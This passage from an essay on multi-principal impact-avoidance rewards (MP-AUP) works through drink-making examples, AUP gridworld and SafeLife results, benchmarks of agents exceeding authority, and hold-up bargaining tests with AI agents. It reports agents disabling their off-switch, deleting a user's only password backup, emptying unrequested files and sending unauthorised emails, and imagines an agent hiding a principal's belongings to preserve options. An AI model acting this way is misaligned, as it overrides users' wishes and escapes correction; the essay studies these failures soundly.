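| 0.5 | 2 turns | 0.09 and 0.91 |

When the deal is only mildly uneven, even a small p is enough to keep the agent in TC. At θ = 0.6, the agent stays if it expects new instructions at least once every 36 turns or so. At θ = 0.9, p has to be at least 0.44. Above θ = 0.95, no value of p keeps the agent in TC. Even an agent certain to get new instructions next turn would move to CC now, because the instruction will almost certainly be to make coffee and starting early gives one extra cup (own calculation).

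The discount factor matters about as much as p. With p = 0.1, the highest weight at which the agent stays is 0.55 if γ is 0.5 and 0.95 if γ is 0.99 (own calculation). A designer who chose p carefully but set γ by habit could get an agent that behaves very differently than intended.

The rule can also make the agent wait for a renegotiation that never comes. Suppose θ = 0.6 and p = 0.1, but the principals never intend to renegotiate. The agent stays in TC forever and loses 0.2 per turn by the terms of the deal. If p really were 0.1, 100 turns would pass without renegotiation only about once in 38,000 cases, so anyone watching that long would conclude that the estimate was wrong. The agent doesn't update, because its p is fixed to make time irrelevant to its planning.

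### A lopsided deal still loses the gem

If θ is 0.9, with p = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 as before, the reward is 3.11 in TC and 3.8 in CC. The agent moves to CC at once, which rules out the gem trade. The coffee principal can then expect 19 instead of the 106.48 she would have expected from waiting and trading, and the tea principal gets 1 instead of 3.52. Most of the loss falls on the coffee principal, whose weight of 0.9 caused the move.

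The agent would do the same even if the gem were worth a million cups to her, because nothing in the agent's reward refers to the gem. When θ is 0.6, the agent keeps the trade possible, but it would wait just as long if there were nothing to trade. A designer could use a larger p as a rough substitute for high stakes. However, to know how much larger, the designer would need the kind of information about later trades that MP-AUP was meant to make unnecessary.

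A simpler repair is to stop using the negotiated weight in the option term. In the assistance game, θ has to appear in both terms because it is the probability of a single fact, but in a deal between two people it is the priority they agreed on for now, which need not match the chance that each will direct the agent later. If each principal's attainable utility gets half the weight in the option term, then at θ = 0.9 the reward is 3.11 in TC and 2.91 in CC, so the agent stays. With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, it stays for every θ strictly between 0 and 1 (own calculation).

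That would make Turner's statement true for this example, but a coffee principal with 99 per cent of the priority might reasonably refuse the deal. The agent would make a tea every turn in case a tea drinker with 1 per cent one day has something to offer the coffee principal.

### Three principals and a coalition

A third principal creates a new problem, because the agent can abandon one principal while keeping its options open for the other two. Turner had hardly considered the case of three principals.

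Suppose a cocoa drinker joins the coffee and tea principals. The agent starts in a hub state, where it makes two thirds of a cup of each drink per turn. From there it can specialise in any one of the three and make two cups of it per turn. It can also move to a shared state, where it makes one cup each of coffee and tea per turn and can still specialise in either. Once it leaves the hub, it can make cocoa only if it specialised in cocoa. The deal gives the coffee and tea principals a weight of 0.45 each and the cocoa principal 0.1.

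With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the table shows how the two states compare (own calculation).

| | Hub | Shared state |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture term | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Attainable utility for coffee | 18.67 | 19 |
| Attainable utility for tea | 18.67 | 19 |
| Attainable utility for cocoa | 18.67 | 0 |
| Total reward | 2.74 | 2.80 |

The agent moves to the shared state, and the cocoa principal gets nothing after the first turn. (In the scaling of Theorem 2.9, the totals are 2.47 and 2.52.) The coffee and tea principals lose no options. Each gains a third of a cup per turn, and their attainable utility rises slightly.

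The agent leaves the hub only narrowly. It would stay if the cocoa principal's weight were at least 0.12, or if p were at least 0.13. Without the option term, he would need a third of the total weight to keep it there, so MP-AUP protects him much better than a fixed weight alone (own calculation). But it doesn't protect him when his weight is small. If the attainable utilities counted equally in the option term, the agent would also stay in the hub, with 2.74 against 2.31.

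Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) independently developed a reward close to MP-AUP in *Be Considerate*. Their agent gets its own reward plus, when it finishes its task, a sum of what others can expect to achieve from the state it leaves behind, weighted by "caring coefficients". One variant gives stronger protection to whoever has least, because the agent counts only the person who would be worst off. They take this idea from the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging a society by its least advantaged members.

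If we replace MP-AUP's option term with this worst-off version and give everybody a coefficient of 1, the hub scores 2.74 and the shared state 0.90, since the cocoa principal could attain nothing in the shared state. But the coefficients must not be the negotiated weights. With weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 as coefficients, the hub scores 0.87 and the shared state 0.90, so the agent abandons the cocoa principal again (own calculation). His small weight makes him the worst off in the hub as well, and reduces the reward for protecting him.

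Heitzig and Potham go further in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), and drop negotiated weights. Their agent tries to preserve people's power, which they define roughly as the number of goals a person can reliably achieve. They measure this from the person's point of view, whereas AUP, they note, uses the agent's point of view to measure what its actions rule out. They combine everyone's power so that a loss to someone with little power counts for more than an equal gain to someone with a lot.

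They require that some losses to one person be so serious that no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up for them. With the example parameter value they give for their formula, halving the number of goals a person can achieve is already such a loss. When two others gain, the threshold is a cut to one third (own calculation). Whether losing cocoa would be that serious depends on what else the cocoa principal can do. This approach protects weak principals better than MP-AUP, but it also ignores the deal they signed. Principals who negotiated over θ may not want an agent that ignores the result.

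### The agent may guard options against the principals

An agent rewarded for keeping options open may also stop people from closing them. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a human eating food. Eating the food will make any future task that involves it impossible, so the agent has an incentive to take the food away.

MP-AUP has the same flaw. If the tea principal decides to give his tea leaves to a friend, the gift would lower his attainable utility, so the agent could earn more reward by hiding the leaves from him to prevent it.

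Krakovna and colleagues remove the incentive to interfere by comparing the agent's situation with what would have happened by default, for example if it had done nothing. The agent gets no credit for keeping a future task possible if the task would have become impossible anyway. They prove that this works when the environment contains no chance events. One version of Turner and colleagues' reward also refers to a default policy, but the default only subtracts an amount that the agent cannot influence, so the agent's behaviour stays the same. To avoid interference, a designer would have to cap each principal's attainable utility at its default level. In the drinks example, with staying in TC as the default, this cap would raise the highest weight at which the agent stays from 0.74 to 0.76 (own calculation), so it would have no downside there. In a real office, though, it may be unclear what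 "doing nothing" means for an agent that works all day.

### Uncertainty about one objective is not a bargain between two

Turner had a more basic reservation about his own derivation. He called the assistance game suggestive, but said that uncertainty about a reward is not obviously equivalent to the mixture of utilities in Harsanyi's theorem.

An agent in an assistance game and an agent bound by a bargain can behave identically until they receive new instructions. If the first thinks coffee is the true objective with probability 0.6, and the second owes the coffee principal 60 per cent of the priority, both maximise 0.6 × coffee + 0.4 × tea. If the first agent then learns that the objective is tea, it concludes that coffee was never worth anything. In the bargain, the coffee principal still wants her coffee after control passes to the tea principal, and the deal still gives her wishes a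 weight of 0.6.

This can reverse the agent's decision. In an example with θ = 0.6, p = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 as before, control passes to the coffee principal with probability 0.6 and to the tea principal with probability 0.4. In the assistance game, waiting in TC is worth 14.26 and moving to CC is worth 11.8. If the agent's behaviour and all the drinks stay the same, but every cup is valued by the negotiated weights both before and after the handover, waiting is worth only 10.17 and moving to CC is still worth 11.8 (own calculation). By the terms of the deal, the agent should therefore specialise at once.

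The second calculation is the one that fits the bargain. The fixed weight in Harsanyi's theorem still applies when somebody else takes control. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) also starts from that fixed weight. By that standard, a handover to the tea principal without compensation is a loss. So if the agent is to wait in TC, something else has to change along with its instructions.

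In the gem trade, the coffee principal would never agree to hand over the agent without the gem as payment. The option term counts 19 for the tea principal when he gains control, but it leaves out her consent and the payment she receives. It also assumes that he gains full control permanently, although he might accept a few turns of tea. The formula would be the same if he could seize the agent, and a change that one side imposes can have very different consequences from a trade.

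A change of taste fits the assistance game much better than a trade does. A principal who wanted coffee and comes to prefer tea needs no payment to switch, and the agent was right to treat her future wishes as uncertain. MP-AUP is therefore better justified for principals who may change their minds than for principals who may trade, although Turner's main example was a trade.

Even then, the option term covers only wishes that one of the principals already has. Because another principal likes tea now, the agent keeps tea available in case a coffee drinker switches to it. If she switched to cocoa instead, the agent would have had no reason to keep cocoa available. A designer could add more possible objectives, but this would require more planning. According to *AssistanceZero*, earlier work on assistance games mostly used around ten possible objectives or fewer, while its method aims to handle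 about 10^400. Random objectives, as in the original AUP, could cover wishes nobody has thought of with less planning.

The derivation also allows for only one change of instructions. The attainable utilities are calculated as if the agent, once it knows the objective, will pursue it for ever. In the drinks example, it would go straight to CC or TT, and the principals would have nothing left to trade in a second renegotiation. They could give the agent a fresh MP-AUP objective after each new deal, but then its estimates of attainable utility would be too high, because they would be based on more specialisation than the agent would ever carry out.

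*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies assistance games in which the human's preferences can differ from round to round. It requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the game starts, and proves fundamental limits on learning the best assistance if preferences can respond to what happens. Turner and colleagues similarly assume that the time at which the human reveals the objective does not depend on the agent's actions. Principals who bargain will often break both assumptions, because the agent's actions affect whether anyone will want to redirect it.

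The assistance game is more natural when there is just one designer. Turner's (2022) doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes reward specification as a repeated process in which designers write a reward, the agent optimises it and the designers then correct it. In that setting, it makes sense to speak of a correct reward that the designers are trying to reach. Heitzig and Potham object that assistance games need a true utility function that exists and can be identified, and there may be no such function for two people who want different drinks.

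Turner hoped someone would either show that MP-AUP approximately solves some class of joint games, under suitable assumptions about renegotiation, or explain how it falls short. The thesis develops the single-designer theory and has no chapter on agents with several principals. The drinks example suggests looking for a positive result in cases where new instructions reflect a real change in what the principals want, the principals don't control the timing, and no principal's weight is very small.

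## Experiments with agents trained to preserve options

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on MP-AUP. The closest evidence comes from 2019–2022 tests of AUP, the single-designer method that MP-AUP builds on. In each test, the experimenters gave the agent a task, then checked what it had damaged or could still do.

### How the AUP penalty works

AUP keeps the reward for the task and subtracts a penalty. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, first tested it in small environments. Its usual form is

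R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no action)|

where R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s. The designer also supplies n auxiliary goals, which earn the agent nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the most discounted utility the agent could produce for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then worked only for that goal. The second Q is the same quantity if it does nothing this turn. The gap between them measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve goal i, and λ sets how much such changes cost. The 2019 version also divides the penalty by the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, so the units of those goals don't matter.

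Suppose the tea and coffee agent has two auxiliary goals, making coffee and making tea, and γ is 0.9. If it stays in TC this turn, it can produce 18.1 discounted cups of either drink. If it moves to CC, it can produce 19 discounted cups of coffee and 1 of tea. These amounts differ by 0.9 for coffee and 17.1 for tea, an average of 9, so the penalty for moving is 9λ. The agent incurs this penalty only once, because nothing it does in CC changes its abilities further. Under the negotiated weight θ, specialising in the favoured drink gains 9 × |2θ − 1|, so the agent stays in TC whenever λ is above |2θ − 1|. At θ = 0.6, it stays if λ is above 0.2 (own calculation).

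The designer doesn't need to know what anyone will want later, because random goals can be used to detect irreversible moves. Each goal assigns every state a random value between 0 and 1, regardless of the drinks involved. In two-thirds of such goals, TC or TT has a higher value than CC, so moving to CC puts the highest-valued state permanently out of reach. For the remaining third, the move changes attainable utility by less than 1 (own calculation). If the agent could easily go back, the move would delay most goals by only a turn or two and reduce their attainable utility only slightly.

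### Five small gridworlds

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested agents trained to preserve options in five gridworlds, small worlds made of squares. The agent had up to 20 turns and, by default, 30 random auxiliary goals. It received a reward of 1 for completing the task. If it caused a particular side effect, the experimenters subtracted 2 from a score the agent couldn't see, so it could not learn from the penalty.

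In the gridworld called Options, the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. An ordinary agent took that route, while the AUP agent went around the crate. In Damage, the ordinary agent bumped into a pacing human and the AUP agent avoided him. The other three worlds tested whether the agent would disable its off-switch, undo a rescue to cancel out its effect, or block a pallet unrelated to its task.

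The full method passed all five tests, while the ordinary agent failed three. Five random goals were enough to produce good behaviour. The agent should have needed an enormous number if the ability to achieve one goal did not help predict the ability to achieve another.

The version that passed every test had a perfect model of its world and used it to plan ahead. A version that learned by trial and error disabled the off-switch because it compared acting with waiting only one turn. An agent that waits one turn can disable the switch on the next, so the two options looked almost the same. The trial-and-error version stopped disabling the switch when it looked several turns ahead.

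Another variant penalised only losses of ability, and agents trained with it also disabled the off-switch, since avoiding shutdown increases what an agent can achieve. The option term in MP-AUP, Turner's rule for several principals, treats every increase in attainable utility as a benefit. The rule therefore lacks the penalty on gains in ability that made AUP agents accept being switched off.

### SafeLife

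These gridworlds had a few dozen states each, while SafeLife, a game based on John Conway's Game of Life, has billions. Its cells live or die according to their neighbours, and an agent can destroy fragile green patterns just by walking near them. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, called side effects a large and unsolved problem and said that AUP needed more research before it could handle such environments.

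Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, managed it with a single auxiliary goal, which the agent acquired in the first of three training stages:

1. For 100,000 steps the agent moved at random, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. That number became the auxiliary goal.
2. For 1 million steps a second network learned how well each action served this goal.
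3. For 3.9 million steps the agent trained on the task reward minus the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The main baseline was an agent trained on the task reward alone with PPO, a standard training algorithm. The side-effect score compared the green cells at the end of a game with how they would have looked without the agent.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
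|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

An agent penalized whenever any cell differed from its starting state did better than AUP on side effects in the second and third tasks, but it earned less reward, and in the fourth task it usually earned none. This cruder penalty works best when only the agent changes the environment, which is rarely true when principals also act on their own.

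The 28 per cent in the first row looks unreliable, because in a separate set of runs on that task, AUP's side effects were just over half of PPO's. Agents also caused more side effects when trained on more levels, and the main comparison tested them on levels they had trained on. A cruder random goal, without the compression step, helped substantially only in the fourth task. With a large enough λ, the agent stopped moving.

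### Redirecting the agent halfway

Neither study gave the agent a new objective, though Turner's argument depends on such a change. In 2022 Turner and colleagues returned to Options and Damage and scored agents as if a new objective arrived at step 10 of 20. The score added what the agent had achieved for that objective in the first ten steps to the most it could still achieve from its state at that point. The agents never saw the new objectives in advance.

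Separate tests used 1,000 random objectives, the designer's intended objective (reaching the goal without the side effect), and the exact opposite of that objective. The table gives the AUP agent's advantage over an ordinary agent.

| | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random objectives on which AUP did better | 780 of 1,000 | 493 of 1,000 |
| Average advantage, random objectives | 15.59 | 1.22 |
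| Median advantage, random objectives | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Advantage on the intended objective | 472 | 495 |
| Advantage on its opposite | −2 | −20 |

At the discount factor of 0.996 used here, a reward of 1 in every turn forever is worth 250 (own calculation), so the typical gain in Options is modest. In Damage, AUP did slightly worse than an ordinary agent on just over half of the random objectives, and Turner and colleagues were unsure why. This may be because the human paces up and down whatever the agent does, and so has little bearing on most random objectives. If so, random objectives are more reliable at protecting what an agent can use than at protecting people.

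The last two rows matter most for an agent with two principals, because they resemble a case where two people want opposite things. The AUP agent had kept the crate out of the corner and could still push it in if told to, while the ordinary agent had already pushed it in and could never get it out. AUP therefore gave up very little on one objective to gain a great deal on the other. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the gain on the intended objective is unsurprising, since they designed AUP to pass those tests.

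### From one designer to two principals

These agents served one designer whose real goal they did not know. Nobody bargained, paid for control or had to consent to the new objective, which the agents received at a fixed time. This is much more like the coffee principal changing her mind than like the gem trade, so the 2022 test supports the part of MP-AUP that was already better justified.

The side effects in the gridworlds were also unnecessary, since the agent could reach its goal without trapping the crate by taking a few extra steps. When θ is 0.6, by contrast, the irreversible move to CC *is* the task, and waiting means giving something up. The third SafeLife task may come closest to this, because the extra green cells left less room to work around them, and there the AUP agent earned less reward than PPO. An experiment on MP-AUP would need tasks in which keeping options open always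 requires a sacrifice, and principals who can decide whether it is worthwhile.

### A reward is not the goal a system ends up with

The case for MP-AUP assumes that an agent given a reward will pursue it. Turner later warned against reading reward functions this way, and he and his colleagues call the reading potentially misleading in a footnote to the 2022 paper. He thinks a reward reinforces whatever computation led to it during training, especially under policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely. He has compared reward to a learning rate set separately for each piece of training data.

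The objection is weak against the gridworld results because those agents were small enough to plan directly or to tabulate the value of every action, so their behaviour followed closely from the reward. It does apply to the SafeLife agents, because they were trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method. They may have learned habits that spared green cells in familiar levels without learning any general tendency to preserve options.

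Suppose a designer trains a large neural network on the MP-AUP reward in thousands of kitchens like the one in the drinks example. Training will strengthen whatever kept the agent in TC, which could be a disposition to stay useful to both principals or a habit of standing still near a kettle. Both would look the same in the kitchens. If the agent then moved to an office, only the disposition to stay useful would stop it from cancelling a contract that the other principal needs.

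This objection doesn't affect the calculations about which policy is best, and MP-AUP can still serve as a standard for judging an agent's behaviour. But it means we can't assume that writing the reward will produce an agent that cares about later deals. Turner and colleagues think the top technical challenge in alignment is reliably instilling any chosen influence on an AI's decisions. In the thesis that collects all three studies, Turner claims to have a method for reducing an agent's impact, but no reliable way to prevent it from seeking power.

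### What current agents do

Most shared agents today are language models that work through files, email and calendars. In a June 2021 addition to his online essay *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner predicted that AUP would work poorly for agents like these, which have no physical presence. When an agent handles nearby objects, its side effects change how well it could achieve other goals, so AUP penalizes them. Effects far from the agent may not change this ability, in which case AUP does not penalize them.

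Researchers have mostly measured how language-model agents handle risky actions, rather than training the agents to avoid side effects, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 office tasks each. In 15.2 per cent of the runs, the agent changed or sent something the user had not authorised. The rate ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

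The worst results came from ambiguous requests. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when there are two with that subject. The agent is in much the same position as one in TC that has not yet learned its objective, except that it can find out by asking. Its instructions were to ask in such cases, but in 38.8 per cent of these runs it acted first, and it usually can't take back an email it has sent.

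Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested agents such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on 150 coding tasks. In one, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding them twice. An agent met the requirement by emptying the first file, which nobody had asked it to touch. Overall, the agents completed 95.1 per cent of the tasks, but only 37.0 per cent without the harm in question. Each task had already led a weaker agent to cause that harm, so these rates don't represent everyday use. They show that more capable agents often do the same.

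How people set up an agent may matter as much as the model. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran about 7,500 tests on four coding products. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that held the only backup of some passwords, and several agents deleted the backup. In paired tests, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but did so 17.1 per cent of the time without that statement. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 per cent for the other three products. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) also attributes part of the problem to the design of agents and their tools, and reports that agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5 per cent of file-management tasks.

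A clear statement of limits therefore helps, but it can only cover situations the two principals foresee. Having the agent ask first is more promising, because the principals can then renegotiate before it acts. But the agent must also know whom to ask, since the coffee principal would happily approve a move to CC.

All these benchmarks count actions that went beyond what the user wanted or allowed. None tests whether an agent avoids an irreversible action that its instructions support. An agent that moved to CC under a deal with θ = 0.6 would get a perfect score on all of them, because the deal authorises the move. The measured rates are therefore evidence that agents sometimes destroy things even when the task gives them no reason to, but are not evidence of how often agents close off later trades.

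*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an early irreversible action limits which corrections are possible later. *Revisable by Design* (2026) examines what happens when new instructions arrive partway through a task. Some actions change nothing, and some can be undone exactly. Others can be repaired only at some loss, such as by apologizing for a mistaken email, and some can't be remedied at all. Once an agent has taken an action that needs repair, no algorithm can avoid the loss. The paper concludes that the only way to reduce these losses is to change the tools or the workflow, by adding ways to undo actions, making actions reversible by default, or delaying irreversible ones.

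For software agents, this may be better than a new reward. It doesn't depend on what the agent learns in training, and the agent can act without waiting for the principals to renegotiate. For example, if a shared folder keeps deleted files for a month, the agent can empty it immediately, and the principals can still recover the files if they renegotiate within the month.

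## When the freedom to renegotiate destroys gains from trade

Being able to recover deleted files helps two principals who both want them back, but it is a problem for a principal who signed the deal because the files would be gone. If an agent keeps options open, they stay open for whoever directs it later, who may want to overturn the deal.

Turner expected later deals partly because principals gain resources. But a principal who has become richer or more powerful may either buy a change to the agent's instructions or force one. *Conservative Agency with Multiple Stakeholders* leaves open which of these the agent should prepare for, and whether the coffee principal should want the agent to wait at all depends on the answer.

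### Consent and reopening

A renegotiation needs every principal's consent. The old deal stays in force unless they all agree to change it, so each will agree only if they expect to do at least as well under the new one. A reopening is a later change that one principal can impose on another. The stronger principal can ignore the old deal, so it no longer protects the weaker one.

Renegotiation by consent has strong theoretical support. *Contract Negotiation and the Coase Conjecture* (Strulovici, 2016) models two parties, one of which privately knows how much it values what is on offer. The other party makes all the proposals, as often as it likes. Any contract they accept binds them until both agree to replace it. After each round there is some chance that the talks break off, which leaves the latest contract in force. If that chance is 1, the first proposal is also the last, and the proposer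 typically offers some inefficient terms to extract more from the other side. As the chance shrinks towards zero, every equilibrium approaches the same efficient outcome. The proof covers only two possible types of private information, and the starting contract still affects who gains. The model also assumes that neither party spends anything before the talks begin.

The option to reopen a deal can leave one principal worse off, even in the simplest version of the drinks example. Suppose there is no gem, nobody's tastes will change, and γ is 0.9. A coffee principal who can lock in CC at once gets 19. If the agent waits a turn and control then goes to either principal with probability 1/2, she gets 1.9 from the first two turns and an even chance of later coffee worth 16.2, so she expects 10 (own calculation). The tea principal's expected total rises from 1 to 10. The agent makes 20 discounted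 drinks either way, so waiting only moves nine of them from her to him. The coffee principal will therefore want the option closed unless the deal protects her or somebody pays her.

A better chance of control can't fully compensate her for waiting, because waiting would give her only 18.1 even if she were certain to keep control. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* suggests that principals could compensate each other with weights in the joint utility function instead of money. Those weights are too coarse here. Raising θ from 0.6 to 0.9 gets the coffee principal no extra cups, because at 0.6 the agent already makes only coffee after the first turn.

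When waiting creates value, the coffee principal has to weigh that value against the risk of losing control of the agent. In the earlier case, where she has a 10 per cent chance of coming to prefer tea, waiting was worth 18.1 to her and moving at once 17.2. If the tea principal might take over the agent in turn 1 and leave her with no drinks from turn 2 onwards, a 5.6 per cent chance of this is enough to cancel her gain from waiting. In the gem game, the stakes are so high that she should wait unless the chance of a takeover exceeds about 84 per cent (own calculation). For ordinary stakes, then, a principal who distrusts the other has good reason to want an irreversible move, because nobody can reopen it.

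MP-AUP makes no allowance for this risk, because its option term doesn't distinguish buying control of the agent from seizing it.

### How a fair-looking offer can prevent an investment

A consent rule stops a takeover. It doesn't stop people from consenting to a bad offer once their alternatives have gone.

Suppose a seller can spend $8,000 adapting a unit to one buyer's equipment. This raises the unit's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, a net gain of $4,000, but the adaptation is useless to anyone else. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted the unit, but no court can verify it, so the two cannot write a contract that makes the price depend on it. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer offers $1,000. The seller loses $7,000 if he accepts and $8,000 if he refuses, so he accepts. A seller who expects this does not adapt the unit, and the $4,000 gain is lost.

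Economists call this hold-up, in which one party will not invest because the other could take the returns in later bargaining. The seller is free to refuse the offer, and accepting it leaves both parties better off than no sale would, which is all that a consent rule requires.

Hold-up also arises in the gem game if the tea principal has to dig for the gem. Suppose digging now guarantees him a gem in turn 1 but is as bad for him as losing five cups of tea. Once he has the gem, the coffee principal, who directs the agent, names the terms. She can offer to keep the agent in TC for just one more turn, which gives him a tea worth 0.81 today. He would accept, because he has no other use for the gem. He foresees this and never digs, so she misses a gem worth 900 to her today (own calculation). His willingness to accept so little made waiting attractive to her when the gem turned up by itself, but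 here it stops him from getting the gem at all.

She can fix this by promising, before he digs, to give him the agent in exchange for the gem. He would then get tea worth 16.2 for five cups' worth of effort. A consent rule, which stops her from lowering the price unless he agrees, is enough to hold her to the promise because anybody can check whether he has handed over a gem. The seller has no such protection, because an outsider can't tell an adapted unit from an unadapted one.

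The standard remedy in his case is an option that gives the buyer the right, but not the duty, to buy the unit for $15,000 after seeing it. An unadapted unit is worth only $10,000 to the buyer, so the buyer will use the option only if the seller has adapted the unit. The seller therefore adapts it and makes $7,000. But if the buyer can let the option lapse and then name a new price, the buyer will again offer $1,000, and the option no longer protects the seller.

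Options can work despite renegotiation when the investment raises the investor's own payoff, a result that goes back to work such as *Option contracts and renegotiation* (Nöldeke and Schmidt, 1995). But when the investment raises only the other side's payoff, as the adaptation and the digging do, a contract open to renegotiation may be no better than no contract at all.

### AI agents and people with the same option

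Junwei Yao and colleagues tested this prediction on AI agents in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played sellers and buyers in 96 invented business scenarios, including one in which the seller could adapt a water treatment unit to fittings in an aquarium's tank walls. Three pairings of the models played each scenario under five sets of terms, for a total of 1,440 games. Each agent's prompt contained the full rules and an instruction to maximise its own side's profit.

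The basic payoffs and four of the five sets of terms came from an experiment with 960 people in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011). The table shows the share of pairs in which both sides took part and the seller adapted the unit.

| Terms | After the seller's decision | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | Buyer names a price | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | Same, but the rules mention $15,000 as a common price | Not tested | 0% |
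| Fixed price | Sale at $15,000 whatever the seller did | 23.4% | 0% |
| Binding option | Buyer may buy at $15,000; otherwise no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | Buyer may buy at $15,000 or name another price | 67.2% | 0% |

AI sellers adapted in all 288 games with the binding option and in none of the 288 games with the renegotiable option. Among people, the renegotiable option raised investment from 22 of 53 pairs to 43 of 64, even though buyers were as free to name a low price as they were with no contract.

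Ordinary concern for the other side's payoff doesn't easily explain the human result, because that concern should have the same effect without a contract. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that a price in a contract becomes a reference point for what each party feels entitled to. In *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, Bartling and Schmidt (2012) also found experimentally that an initial contract has a highly significant effect when a buyer and a seller renegotiate. The AI agents showed no sign of this. Mentioning $15,000 as a common price changed nothing, and neither did writing it into an option that the buyer could drop.

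The sellers were right to be pessimistic about the AI buyers. No seller adapted without a binding option, so Yao and colleagues separately told buyers that the seller had adapted and asked what they would pay. No buyer offered more than $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000.

These results match the textbook so exactly that the models might have recited it. To test this, the researchers changed the numbers. In some games the option price was below the value of the unadapted unit, for example $10,000 for a unit already worth $14,000. The buyer would buy such a unit anyway, so adapting it would only cost the seller money. None of the 48 sellers adapted. In other games adapting would have secured the sale, but at a loss, for example with a price of $21,000 and a cost of $30,000. GPT-6.1 Sol never signed such a contract as a seller. Opus did, but it never adapted in the nine games where both sides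 signed. A model that had only learned that options encourage investment would have adapted in both kinds of game. The second test covers only those nine games, though, and provides no evidence about Sol.

To test whether the instruction to maximise profit explained these results, the researchers removed it in a further experiment. Sellers still adapted in every game with the binding option and in none with the renegotiable option or no contract. One of the two wordings of the rules still described payoffs as profit, but the results were the same with the other wording.

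Every game was one-shot, and the prompts said that the parties would never meet again. Two principals who share a household robot deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them other reasons to keep promises. The two-agent games also used only two leading models, and Opus never played against itself. The human figures come from a different laboratory, with different incentives, so the size of the gap between people and AI agents is less certain than its direction.

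The table still suggests that it matters in practice whether principals bargain in person or through AI agents. When people bargain in person, a price in the first deal may protect an investment even if they can renegotiate that price. There is no evidence that it does so in one-off dealings between profit-seeking AI agents.

### A bet on the weather

When the principals have different beliefs, some gains from trade depend on keeping options open for a while and then not letting anyone reopen the deal.

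When principals disagree about how the world works, a fixed θ is not enough. Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal policy must then judge what an action will do for each principal by that principal's own beliefs, and must shift priority, as observations come in, towards whoever predicted them better. Each principal starts with a weight, which the agent multiplies by the probability that principal had given to what the agent then observed. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayesian updating, where a hypothesis gains credibility by predicting the evidence.

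Suppose the coffee and tea principals start with equal weights. She thinks the probability of rain in turn 1 is 0.8, and he thinks it is 0.2. If it rains, her weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and his becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Her share of the total weight, θ, is then 0.8, so the agent should make coffee. If it stays dry, θ falls to 0.2 and the agent should make tea.

Both principals prefer this plan to equal shares in TC, which would give each of them 1 per turn. She expects two coffees per turn with probability 0.8, or 1.6 on average, and he expects 1.6 teas per turn by his own forecast. Counting the first two turns, when the agent waits in TC for the weather, each expects a discounted total of 14.86 instead of 10 (own calculation).

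An agent that moved to CC in turn 0 would make the bet impossible, because it could not give the tea principal their winnings if the weather stayed dry. A coin toss at the start can replace TC when the principals have the same beliefs, but it gives each of them an expected total of only 10. This changes the earlier conclusion that specialising loses nothing in a one-off deal, because when beliefs differ, an option can be worth keeping even if nobody will ever renegotiate.

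The gain disappears if the loser can reopen the deal. If it rains and the tea principal insists on going back to equal shares, the agent stays in TC. If the coffee principal could do the same after dry weather, each would expect 10 again, and neither would have had any reason to bet (own calculation). After rain, however, the tea principal has to act before the agent reaches CC, because nobody can make it produce tea from there. The irreversible move to CC would have ruined the bet in turn 0, but after the rain it secures the coffee principal's winnings.

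A consent rule does not destroy these gains, since the winner would have to agree to any change. It can even increase them, as a small addition to one of Critch's examples shows. Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 27. No agent that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities when it cuts the cake can produce this plan.

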